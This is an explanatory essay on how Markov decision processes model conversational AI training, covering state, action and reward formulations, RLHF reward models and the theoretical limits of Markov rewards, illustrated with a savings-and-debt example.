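# Where the Markov decision process fits conversational AI and where it breaks down

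## Markov decision processes and three ways to divide a conversation into steps

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential choice. In each state, an agent picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that searches for good behaviour in an MDP by trial and error. For a long time, its best-known applications were robots, board games and video games. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), its large-scale use on language models began in 2022 with InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Developers who train conversational AI this way treat the conversation so far as the state, the text the model writes as the action, and a score for that text as the reward.

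In a conversation, unlike in a board game, a person writes half of the messages. That person knows things they have not typed, and their next message depends on what the assistant writes. How well an MDP models this depends on how its states, actions, transitions and rewards are defined.

### The parts of the model

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define an MDP by six parts:

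- S, the set of states
- A, the set of actions
- P(s′ | s, a), the transition function: the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s
- R(s, a), the reward function: a number for taking action a in state s
- d₀, the probability distribution over starting states
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the main parts of a Markov decision process with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. The transition function is the physics of the room, which the thermostat cannot change.

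"Markov" refers to a condition on the transitions. Given the current state and action, the next state is independent of everything earlier:

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The reward must also depend only on the current state and action. In practice, this means the state has to include everything from the past that still affects the next state or reward. If the heater takes ten minutes to warm up, the next reading is harder to predict from the room temperature alone, so the state needs a second number for how hot the heater already is.

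A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. For a conversational assistant, the policy is the language model. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and the return is the sum of its discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for about 73% as much as an immediate one. With γ = 1 it counts in full, which Yang and colleagues describe as the common setting for language models, since the episodes are finite. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from s onwards under a given policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in s and then following the policy.

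Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still be the best one if it leads to high-value states. Asking the user a question is often such an action.

### Where the reward comes from

The thermostat's reward can be written in one line, but nobody knows how to do that for good advice. Yang and colleagues sort the rewards now used on language models into three kinds: fixed rules, such as checking whether the final answer matches or the code passes its tests; verdicts from another language model; and scores from a reward model, a network that learns from human or AI judgements. Fixed rules need an answer key, and most conversations don't have one.

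Developers usually build a reward model from comparisons, because people find it hard to put consistent numbers on behaviour and much easier to say which of two replies is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that each reply y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ is a logistic function of the difference:

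P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network's scores to minimise the loss, −log P, for the choices people made. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen reply scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

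Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this reward model in place of the missing reward function. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, describes the method that later work built on. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine replies to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and trained a reward model on those pairs. Then they had the language model answer customers' prompts, scored each answer with the reward model, and adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model limited how far the language model could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

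Demonstrations are another source of reward. Where a record of competent behaviour exists, researchers can train a system to imitate it, as the makers of the early self-driving system ALVINN did with human drivers. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour, then trains a policy on it. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, place language models in this family because every part of the MDP except the reward is known in text generation. But Kaufmann and colleagues note that demonstrations do not generally determine a single reward. The transcripts of a financial adviser who always asks about debts, for instance, would look the same whether the adviser cared about the client or about the regulator. They also note that the method needs good demonstrations and struggles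 to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not act the way they would like a machine to act.

### One conversation, divided three ways

Suppose two users send an assistant the same message: "I have $20,000 in savings. Should I put it in an index fund?" User A has a steady income, while User B owes exactly $20,000 next month and hasn't mentioned it. An index fund holds a broad range of stocks, and its price can fall sharply in a few weeks.

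The assistant can answer the question, give only general caution (markets can fall, consider speaking to a professional), or first ask a question, such as when the user will need the money. A straightforward yes may serve reader A well but leave reader B unable to pay. General caution is unlikely to ruin anyone, but it gives reader A little guidance and may not stop reader B. Asking first delays reader A by one message and gives reader B a chance to mention the debt.

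To turn this into an MDP, we have to decide what counts as a step. In the token-level MDP, each action is one token, which is a word or piece of a word. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as all the tokens so far, including the user's prompt, and the transition as adding the new token to the end. If the assistant has written "Index funds" and then picks "can", the next state is certain to be the user's message followed by "Index funds can". All the randomness comes from the policy. The reward is normally zero until the token that ends the reply, when the reward model scores the whole text.

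The response-level bandit treats the whole reply as a single action. A bandit is a choice with an immediate reward and no later steps. In a *contextual* bandit, the choice can depend on some information, here the user's message. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) calls the same thing a response-level MDP but leaves out the transition function because the episode ends after one step. InstructGPT was trained this way, with each episode consisting of a prompt, a reply and a reward.

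In the turn-level MDP the action is again a whole reply, but the user then writes back. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) defines the state at turn h as the transcript up to and including the user's latest message. The assistant adds a reply, and the user's next message is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the transcript and that reply. The transcript with both messages added is the next state. After a set number of turns, a reward model scores the entire conversation. Other versions keep less in the state. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), for instance, the states are summaries of the conversation.

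| | Token-level MDP | Response-level bandit | Turn-level MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The user's message plus the reply so far, such as "When will" | The user's message | Everything that either side has said so far |
| Action | The next token, such as "you" | A whole reply: the answer, the general caution or the question | A whole reply: the answer, the general caution or the question |
| Transition | Append the token, with certainty | None; the episode ends | Append the reply and then the user's next message, which could be "not for years" or "I owe it next month" |
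| Reward | Usually zero until the reply ends, then one score for the reply | One score for the reply | One score at the end of the conversation, or one for each turn |
| The user's answer | Absent | Absent | Part of the next state |

Only the turn-level MDP includes the user's answer. In the other two, the assistant can ask when the user will need the money, but the episode ends with that question. Reader B never mentions the debt, the assistant never gives a second reply, and the reward model has to score the question without the information it would have drawn out.

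*RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the token-level MDP, as researchers usually set it up, reduces to the bandit. Appending a token involves no chance and the reward arrives only when the reply is complete, so choosing tokens one at a time just builds up the single action that earns the reward. This seems right for the savings conversation. Both formulations cover only the text from the user's message to the end of the first reply, so neither lets the assistant find anything out. They may differ in how well training can do credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions contributed to a later result.

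Whether an MDP includes the user's response depends on where the episode ends, not on the size of the actions. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes token-level MDPs that span several turns. Each step within a reply adds one token, but the user's message arrives between replies as a block, and the paper says this unevenness makes values harder to estimate. When each action is a whole reply, a single-turn task is a contextual bandit and a multi-turn task is a standard MDP, according to *SeeUPO* (2026). *ATPO* (2026), on medical dialogue, nests an MDP over tokens inside an MDP over turns. By default, a token-level episode ends with the reply, and "token-level MDP" here refers to that default.

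A bandit's state can also include a long conversation. Gao and colleagues describe the usual shortcut for dialogue data, which is to treat everything before the last reply as one long prompt and train only the last reply. The assistant can then read the user's earlier answers, but the replies that prompted them came from whatever model produced the dataset. The assistant under training therefore gets no credit for a good question and no practice with the conversations that its own questions would start. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026), which studies how to choose among several language models at each turn, identifies a special case in which the shortcut loses nothing. If the user's future messages do not depend on the preceding dialogue, the dialogue splits into separate single-turn problems. Reader B's messages do depend on it, because the assistant's question led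 B to mention the debt.

Even in the turn-level MDP, the assistant cannot observe which reader it is talking to. In *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), each episode starts by drawing a user profile that governs everything the simulated user says and decides, and the agent never sees it. Readers A and B correspond to two such profiles. Hidden facts like these are a reason to use a partially observable MDP, in which the agent acts on probabilities over states it cannot see.

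### Three questions for every part

When an assistant handles the savings question badly, the cause may be the mathematics, the data or the choice of whom to please. Each needs a different repair, and it is easy to blame the mathematics for problems caused by the other two. We can tell them apart by asking three questions about each of the state, the action and the reward.

**Can the formalism represent what is wanted?** It can if some choice of states, actions and rewards makes the desired behaviour the optimal policy. In the response-level bandit, the optimal policy asks the clarifying question if that question has a high enough score. But the bandit leaves out the reason for asking, which is that the answers "not for years" and "I owe it next month" call for different second replies. A designer or labeler therefore has to estimate what the question is worth and include that in its score.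 In the turn-level MDP, the question's worth follows from the value of the states it leads to.

A turn-level MDP may represent the value of asking a question, but developers can't learn that value from a dataset that contains only comparisons between first replies. Such data don't record what reader B would have said, and more comparisons of the same kind won't add it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons between replies to one prompt also reveal only differences in score. They can rank the answer, the caution and the question, but not show whether even the best is acceptable. This matters to anyone who wants to cap harm at a fixed level, as constrained MDPs do with a limit on expected cost.

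An MDP takes its reward function as given, so it does not settle whose judgement the reward should reflect. In RLHF, that judgement is seldom the user's. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labelers did not write most of the customers' prompts they judged, so they had to infer what each customer intended and could get it wrong. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model with one score per reply treats the remaining disagreements as noise around that score, although some of them may be differences between people who want different things. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists the idea that RLHF extracts users' preferences uniformly as one of the method's presumptions.

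The researchers' instructions also affected the scores. During InstructGPT's training they prioritized helpfulness to the user, but for the final evaluations they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Given the same prompt and replies, a labeler might favour the direct answer about the index fund under the training instructions and the general caution under the evaluation instructions. Either set of scores could be used as the reward in an MDP.

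## Conversation histories as states

The turn-level MDP uses the whole conversation history as its state. The Markov property therefore holds for any user, but learning is harder because almost every state is new.

### Why the Markov property holds

Let hₜ be the history just before the assistant's reply aₜ, and let oₜ₊₁ be the message the user sends back. The next history appends both:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + aₜ + oₜ₊₁

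The Markov property follows at once: given hₜ and aₜ, the earlier histories and replies can't change the probability of hₜ₊₁, because hₜ already contains them. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, builds a general theory of reinforcement learning on this fact. An environment there is any rule that turns a history and an action into probabilities for the next observation and reward. Hutter assumes nothing else about it and can still write a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the value of the histories it may lead to:

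Q\*(h, a) = Σ P(o, r | h, a) · [r + γV\*(h′)]

The sum runs over possible observations o and rewards r, h′ is the history with the new step added, and V\*(h′) is the value of the best action from there.

Hidden facts about the user do not break the property. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025), in *Planning without Search*, point out that the true state of a dialogue includes the other participants' thoughts and intentions, which the assistant can't see. They get back to an ordinary MDP by taking the history of all utterances as the state. To see why this works, suppose that one in ten people who send the savings message are like reader B and owe the money next month. When the assistant asks about timing, 80% of these debtors mention the debt and the rest say "not soon". Everyone else says "not soon". The chance that the next message mentions a debt is then 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, and the chance of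 "not soon" is 92%. With u standing for the kind of user, the general formula is:

P(o | h, a) = Σᵤ P(u | h) · P(o | u, h, a)

Summing over the hidden user gives a result that depends only on the history and the reply. Rewards can be averaged the same way. After "not soon", about 2% of the remaining users (2 in 92) are debtors, and that share helps determine the probabilities for the next message.

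The assistant still doesn't know who it is talking to after this rewriting, which treats the difference between readers A and B as chance. The optimal policy over histories is therefore the best that any assistant could do without seeing the user's circumstances. The history determines the probabilities P(u | h), which are the beliefs of a partially observable MDP. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same approach in practice. It sets up its tasks as partially observable MDPs and then has the model generate each token from the full history.

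### Almost every history is new

A room passes through 19 degrees many times a day, so an algorithm controlling the heater can count how often turning it on at that temperature leads to 20. A conversation never returns to an earlier state, because every turn makes the history longer. Separate conversations may start with the same short message, but few still match after a turn or two, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different messages of 20 tokens. As Hutter puts it, "no history ever repeats", so an algorithm cannot learn by counting visits to histories. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) calls the full history "always sufficient but not very useful" as a state for the same reason.

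All learning therefore depends on generalisation. What a network learns from a conversation about $20,000 has to carry over to one about $25,000 with a typo in it. The Markov property guarantees that each history has a correct value, but not that a network can estimate it from other histories. Adding the words "I owe it next month" to a transcript may reverse the appropriate reply, and transcripts with no sentence in common may call for the same reply.

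Hutter's way out is a map φ that sorts histories into a small number of states. For the savings question, φ might keep only the amount, the date when the user needs the money and any debts. The reduced process is an MDP if all histories in the same state give the same probabilities for the next state and reward:

P(s′, r | h₁, a) = P(s′, r | h₂, a) whenever φ(h₁) = φ(h₂)

When this holds, the optimal policy of the small MDP is also optimal for the original problem. A map that leaves out debts does not meet this condition. It puts readers A and B in the same state even after B has mentioned the debt, though their next messages will differ.

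Hutter's main theorem shows that even if the reduced process is not Markov, an MDP with the same small set of states still yields a nearly optimal policy, provided that histories in the same state have nearly the same optimal values. Hutter suggests that this may explain why algorithms designed for MDPs sometimes work well outside them. The result is encouraging for dialogue, but it doesn't provide a way to identify which histories have similar values. The framework also assumes a fairly small set of actions, and there are too many possible whole replies to meet that assumption.

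No map suits every purpose. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of small details in an image, which are irrelevant to driving a car but can determine the price of a painting. A map that kept everything of potential interest would have to keep the whole history. Similarly, a user's remark that the landlord is selling the flat is irrelevant when they ask about fund fees, but matters a great deal when they ask how much cash to keep.

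### Truncation, summaries and memory

Long conversations can outgrow the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. Suppose the window holds ten messages and reader B mentioned the debt in the second. By the thirteenth message, the visible text may be identical to reader A's. Knowing about the missing message would still raise the predicted chance that reader B will bring up a payment deadline. The visible text is therefore not a Markov state, because it omits information that helps predict what happens next.

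Other ways of saving space also have drawbacks. *MarkovSim* (2026) points out that a summary may omit what a later task needs, and that notes in external storage are useful only if the model retrieves them at the right time. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) adds that facts can get lost even in a complete history, when they are buried in a long record or scattered across turns. It lists the resulting errors as omitting facts, drifting from the user's intent, acting too early and breaking constraints.

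*CompactionRL* (2026) includes summary writing in training. When the history nears the limit, the model summarises the goal, the actions so far, important observations, unresolved errors and likely next steps. It then continues from the summary and a short stretch of recent text. Hong and colleagues define the state as the full history, but they also train on summaries. Their dialogue summaries describe what the participants are thinking rather than what they said.

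Researchers disagree about whether the process is still an MDP when the model compresses its own history. *FoldAct* (2025) argues that compression breaks a basic assumption of reinforcement learning, because the model writes part of what it will later observe. It adds a training penalty when the model acts differently on the compressed text than it would on the full history. *Agent-R1* (2025) argues that the transitions are still well defined if a rule builds the context from a stored history.

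The two papers use different definitions of the state. If the state is the stored transcript, the process is still Markov, and the assistant acts on a partial view of the state. If the state is the summary, the process may not be Markov, because transcripts with the same summary can lead to different next messages. Training also changes how the model summarises, which changes the transition probabilities. *Agent-R1* is therefore right that the mathematics still applies. But the best policy based on summaries may perform worse than the best policy based on full transcripts, unless the summaries keep the information that matters.

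When memory carries over between conversations, the current transcript leaves out earlier events that still affect what happens next. Say reader B mentioned the debt last week, the assistant saved a note, and today's conversation opens with the index fund question. We can't average over the possible pasts as we did over hidden users, because the mix of pasts depends on how the assistant behaved in them, and training changes that behaviour. Users remember too, so the problem exists even if the assistant has no memory. Adding the saved notes to the state restores what the assistant knows. But to fully restore the Markov property, and to give the assistant credit for a useful note, an episode would have to cover all of a user's conversations, which would make the histories even longer.

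### Scoring finished conversations

A common complaint about MDPs is that the reward depends only on the current state and action, while people judge whole conversations. They may want the assistant to ask at most one question, or never to contradict itself. If the state is the full history, this complaint lapses. Let u(h) be any score for a complete conversation. Set the reward to zero at every turn except the last, and to u(h) at the end. With γ = 1, the return is exactly u(h). Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a version that spreads the reward over the turns, in which each new exchange earns the change in score:

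reward = u(history with the new exchange) − u(history before it)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the total is the final score minus the initial one. Bowling and colleagues point out that, in general, computing this reward requires remembering the whole history.

The result eliminates a well-known counterexample. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that a designer with a set of acceptable policies in mind cannot always find a Markov reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. Their example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal.

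In a dialogue version, a user wants two arguments about index funds, one for and one against, in either order. If the state records only whether the first or second argument is due, no reward function can express this request. If the state is the conversation history, the reward for the second argument can be 1 when it takes the opposite side from the first and 0 otherwise.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. They sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of some small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. Abel and colleagues chose to keep the states fixed, and they doubted that rewards on histories are a reasonable target for learning, since the number of histories grows so fast with length. Developers of conversational AI have already accepted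 that difficulty, because their states are histories and their reward models can take entire transcripts as input.

Bowling and colleagues use four axioms from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility to specify which preferences a score u(h) can capture. The axioms apply to preferences between lotteries over histories, such as a 90% chance of one conversation and a 10% chance of another.

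- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** A is at least as good as B exactly when a given chance of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

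If and only if preferences satisfy all four, some score u exists whose average ranks the lotteries correctly. A reward on histories then follows from the construction above. A reward on the latest exchange alone needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same exchange t in front of two conversations multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that depends only on t. The score then satisfies:

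u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

The request for two opposing arguments violates this axiom because the preference between continuations reverses depending on which side the first argument took. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken a preference but not reverse it. If states are conversation histories, designers don't need the fifth axiom, but they still need the other four.

### Two users who should get the same answer

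Rewards cannot express some requirements, even when they are defined on full histories. Suppose a nurse and an electrician with identical finances each ask whether to put their savings in an index fund, and each mentions their job. The designer requires only that both get the same answer, whether yes or no.

Let h₁ be the nurse's history and h₂ the electrician's, with probabilities p and 1 − p, both above zero. A policy that answers x to the nurse and y to the electrician has the value:

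V(x, y) = p · r(h₁, x) + (1 − p) · r(h₂, y)

Add up the values of the two consistent policies, then those of the two mixed ones. Both sums contain each of the four reward terms exactly once, so:

V(yes, yes) + V(no, no) = V(yes, no) + V(no, yes)

No reward on histories can make both consistent policies, "yes to both" and "no to both", optimal while making the mixed policies, which say yes to one and no to the other, worse. If both consistent policies have the optimal value V\*, then the values of the two mixed policies also average V\*. Neither can exceed V\*, so both equal it.

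Abel and colleagues' counterexample rests on the same reasoning, but here memory doesn't solve the problem. The two arguments about index funds appear in one history, so a reward can depend on how they compare, but the nurse's and the electrician's conversations never share a history, however long they go on.

Letting the consistent policies have different values, as long as each has a higher value than both mixed ones, doesn't help. The values of the consistent policies would then have a larger sum than those of the mixed policies, but the two sums are equal. Abel and colleagues show that this looser standard does make some other demands expressible. For example, if the designer only wanted to avoid "no to both", a reward of 1 for each yes would rank that policy last.

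In Bowling and colleagues' terms, the demand for equal treatment violates independence. It is better for the electrician to hear the same answer as the nurse, whether that answer is yes or no. Under independence, the ranking of the electrician's conversations can't depend on what happens in the nurse's.

The designer can still choose one of the consistent policies and reward it. If yes earns 1 and no earns 0, the only optimal policy says yes to both users. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, accept that if a task is just one desired policy, with a definite action in each state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. This works well when the designer knows the right answer, but it requires someone to choose yes over no, which the demand for equal treatment left open. The reward also misranks policies that fall short of the optimum. If the two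 users are equally common, saying yes to one and no to the other scores 0.5, while saying no to both scores 0. An imperfectly trained assistant can therefore raise its score by treating the two users differently. Since training seldom finds the optimum, Skalse and Abate ask whether a reward ranks all policies correctly, not just the best one.

A designer who wants to leave the answer open can add constraints. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that two limits on expected totals are enough for Abel and colleagues' counterexample. The same method can be applied here by scoring a yes to the nurse as +1 and a yes to the electrician as −1. If the two users are equally common, both consistent policies average 0 and the mixed ones average 0.5 and −0.5, so limits at 0.25 and −0.25 separate them. However, an assistant that tosses a coin for each user also averages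 0, and it gives the two users different answers half the time. The limits constrain only the difference between the users' chances of a yes, so they can't guarantee matching answers. Another option is to put both conversations in one training episode and reward agreement. This works because it changes the MDP so that its state contains both transcripts.

### Several objectives, risk and what remains possible

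Rewards on histories can express any ranking of assistants by the average of some per-conversation score, but generally not a ranking by a nonlinear function of such averages. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to state an objective and treats these two kinds of ranking separately. The distinction helps in interpreting Skalse and Abate's results, which concern three classes of task and do not all carry over to histories.

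In multi-objective tasks, an agent has several rewards and a rule for trading them off. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express the rule only if it amounts to a weighted sum. Suppose a developer scores an assistant on usefulness and safety and judges it by the lower of its two averages. An assistant that always gives a direct answer averages 10 for usefulness and 0 for safety. One that always gives general caution averages 0 and 10. An assistant that does each half the time averages 5 and 5, so the developer prefers it to both. But under any single reward, its value is the average of the other two values, so it can't be higher than both. Using conversation histories as states doesn't change this, although a reward at the end of each conversation could equal the lower of the two scores *within* that conversation. A strict priority for honesty, with helpfulness only as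 a tie-breaker, generally can't be expressed as a single reward either.

Skalse and Abate compare this theorem to one by the economist John Harsanyi, in which the rewards belong to different people and the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The weights then determine whose judgement counts, but the theorem does not specify them.

A Markov reward may be able to express risk-sensitive tasks when the states are conversation histories. Suppose general caution always scores 5, while a direct answer scores 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The direct answer has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious developer may prefer the sure 5. Taking the square root of each score reflects this preference, since caution then averages 2.24 and the direct answer 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can apply a nonlinear function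 like this to another reward's returns; it can only rescale them and add a constant. But their proof covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, and they note that the result can fail when the states form a tree, as histories do because each has a single predecessor.

They regard this exception as minor because building the new reward would require detailed knowledge of the environment. That seems wrong for dialogue, because a developer with a finished transcript and its total score can take the square root of the score without predicting anything about users.

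A single reward cannot express some other attitudes to risk. For example, a developer might rank assistants by their average score minus four times the variance. Suppose one assistant always scores 0, another always scores 1, and a third behaves like one or the other with equal probability. The third has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it gets −0.5 and ranks below both of the others. Under any single reward, its average would have to fall between theirs.

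Developers can still train for some of these objectives. Skalse and Abate suggest that when the trade-off is a smooth function of the averages, an algorithm can follow the function's gradient directly. Subramani and colleagues caution that none of the formalisms they compared is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

Modal tasks, Skalse and Abate's third class, concern what *could* happen. Their example is an instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. For an assistant that can also buy the fund, a similar rule is that the user must always be able to stop the purchase before the money moves. Whether they can depends on how long the broker waits and how quickly the user replies, and the transcript may record neither. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can match a modal task in any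 one environment, but that no single reward matches it in every environment, except in trivial cases. Suppose a developer trains the assistant with a user simulator, a language model that plays the user and always replies within a minute. A reward that correctly marks which transcripts leave the simulated user time to object will be wrong for real users who take a day to reply.

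## Open-ended text as actions

A thermostat has two actions, and a chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves. An assistant with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write 50,000²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁴⁰, different 200-token replies. Like conversation histories, replies of that length almost never repeat, so an algorithm can't learn their values by counting. The token-level MDP has the same problem because, although it has only 50,000 actions at each step, 200 steps lead to the same 10⁹⁴⁰ replies.

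### How a pretrained model narrows the choice

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, and a pretrained language model gives them almost no probability. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how much choice remains using a "branching factor", roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, averaged over a reply. Training models to follow instructions and human preferences cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. With a branching factor of 1.2 throughout, a model writing 200 tokens would in effect choose among about 7 × 10¹⁵ replies, which is far fewer than the 10⁹⁴⁰ possible strings but still too many to try.

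Some reinforcement learning algorithms don't need to compare all the possible replies. REINFORCE, one of the simplest, has the model write a reply and subtracts a baseline, such as the average of earlier scores, from the reply's score. It then makes that reply more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. The update changes the network's weights, so it also changes how likely the model is to write similar replies that it has never written before.

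Earlier studies had found REINFORCE too erratic for large action sets. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) respond in *Back to Basics* that those studies started from random or weak models. In the language model they examined, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 of 32,000 tokens had over 90%. In one of their dialogue tests, REINFORCE's replies beat the reference replies 55.3% of the time, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 32.0% for PPO, a more complicated algorithm.

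### Replies the model never tries

Concentrated probability also limits exploration, because training can only reinforce replies that the model writes. Suppose an assistant responds to the savings message with a clarifying question once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise gives a general warning. A reward for asking, however high, has no effect until the first question appears, which takes 10,000 replies on average.

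Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by rewarding models only for producing a particular film quote. Qwen2-7B started with a probability of about 3.5% of producing the quote, made no progress for about 40 training steps, and then learned to produce it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned to. The models also differ in size, so the results don't establish a threshold for the starting probability.

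Models learned quickly if the researchers first fine-tuned them on examples that included the quote. Giving partial credit for near misses also worked, even for behaviour that the model almost never produced at first. Developers can easily use the first method in dialogue by fine-tuning on examples of good clarifying questions. Partial credit is harder to use, because the researchers based it on the number of edits between each output and a known target, and the savings question has no single correct reply.

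Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, express the difficulty as a ratio:

C = the largest value, over all prompts x and replies y, of π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

Here π₀ is the starting model and π\* is the best policy under a penalty for drifting from π₀. C is roughly the number of replies the starting model must write before one earns a high reward by chance. If π₀ asks the clarifying question once in 10,000 attempts and π\* asks it nine times in ten, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.0001, or 9,000. If all wordings of the question earn the same reward, the ratio is 9,000 for each wording, whether there are ten or a million. The difficulty therefore depends on how rarely the starting model asks the question, not on the 10⁹⁴⁰ possible strings.

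For a simplified class of models, Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that learns by sampling replies needs at least about C samples in the worst case, up to a ceiling set by the drift penalty. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a related result that, in the worst case, any algorithm may need exponentially many reward scores to improve much on the starting model. Neither result predicts how long a typical training run will take.

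An algorithm can also explore actively by seeking out varied and informative replies instead of waiting for them. According to Foster and colleagues, this can greatly reduce the number of scores needed, but not the amount of sampling. Variety in the text may also be superficial. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) warns that different tokens can have similar meanings. For example, an assistant could reword "markets can fall" many times without ever asking about the debt.

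### One sentence, several acts

Speech-act theory separates a speaker's words from what the speaker does with them. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three acts: uttering words with a certain meaning (the locutionary act), doing something in uttering them, such as warning or promising (the illocutionary act), and affecting the listener, such as by alarming them (the perlocutionary act). John Searle later set out the conditions for particular illocutionary acts. On his account, someone who advises an action presents it as being in the listener's interest, while someone who warns of an event presents it as against that interest.

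Suppose the assistant writes "You could always just wait." If the user has been comparing an index fund with a savings account, the assistant is suggesting a third option. If the user has just said "I owe it all next month, but the fund keeps going up", the assistant is warning against buying. If the user has said they will invest once somebody promises that prices never fall, the assistant is probably joking.

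A turn-level MDP can represent the words as the action, the illocutionary act (what the speaker does by saying them, such as suggesting or warning) as a function of the action and the history, and the effect on the user as part of the next state. The same sentence can therefore have a high value in one conversation and a low value in another. Learning these values is harder than representing them, because a good score for a sentence as a suggestion is weak evidence of its value as a warning.

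Many strings can also perform the same act. "When will you need the money?" and "Is any of this money already spoken for?" are both clarifying questions. As with merging histories, a planner can treat two replies as one action without loss if they bring the same reward and the same probabilities for what happens next. These two questions may not meet that condition. If 80% of debtors mention their debt after the first question and 95% do after the second, merging the questions hides a difference that matters to reader B.

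### Choosing from a fixed list

The oldest remedy is to replace text with a short list of dialogue acts, such as "ask about timing", "recommend" and "give general caution". *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) still describes the actions in goal-oriented dialogue as a limited set of intents, whereas the actions in reasoning tasks are open text. According to *DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025), dialogue planners before large language models learned to predict these acts from annotated conversations. They worked only in their own domains and often failed to adapt as users' behaviour changed.

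In DialogXpert, a language model proposes four acts from a list at each turn, a small value network picks one, and a language model puts it into words. The value network learns by Q-learning, which requires finding the highest-valued action in the next state, a step that is easy with a handful of acts but impossible with 10⁹⁴⁰ strings. In tests on negotiation, emotional support and tutoring, DialogXpert succeeded in over 94% of conversations and took fewer than three turns on average. Language models played the users and supplied the rewards.

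A list leaves out any act that its author didn't think of or didn't want. A broker's list might contain "recommend a fund" and "explain the fees" but not "advise against investing". The planner could then be optimal for its MDP and still never tell reader B to keep the money. Whoever writes the list therefore shapes the assistant's behaviour before anyone defines a reward.

A reply can also perform several acts at once, such as recommending a fund and asking about debts. In *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the planner chooses a sequence of up to five skills from a fixed pool. This allows more combinations, but the number of actions grows quickly. A pool of 20 skills gives about 1.9 million ordered sequences of five different skills.

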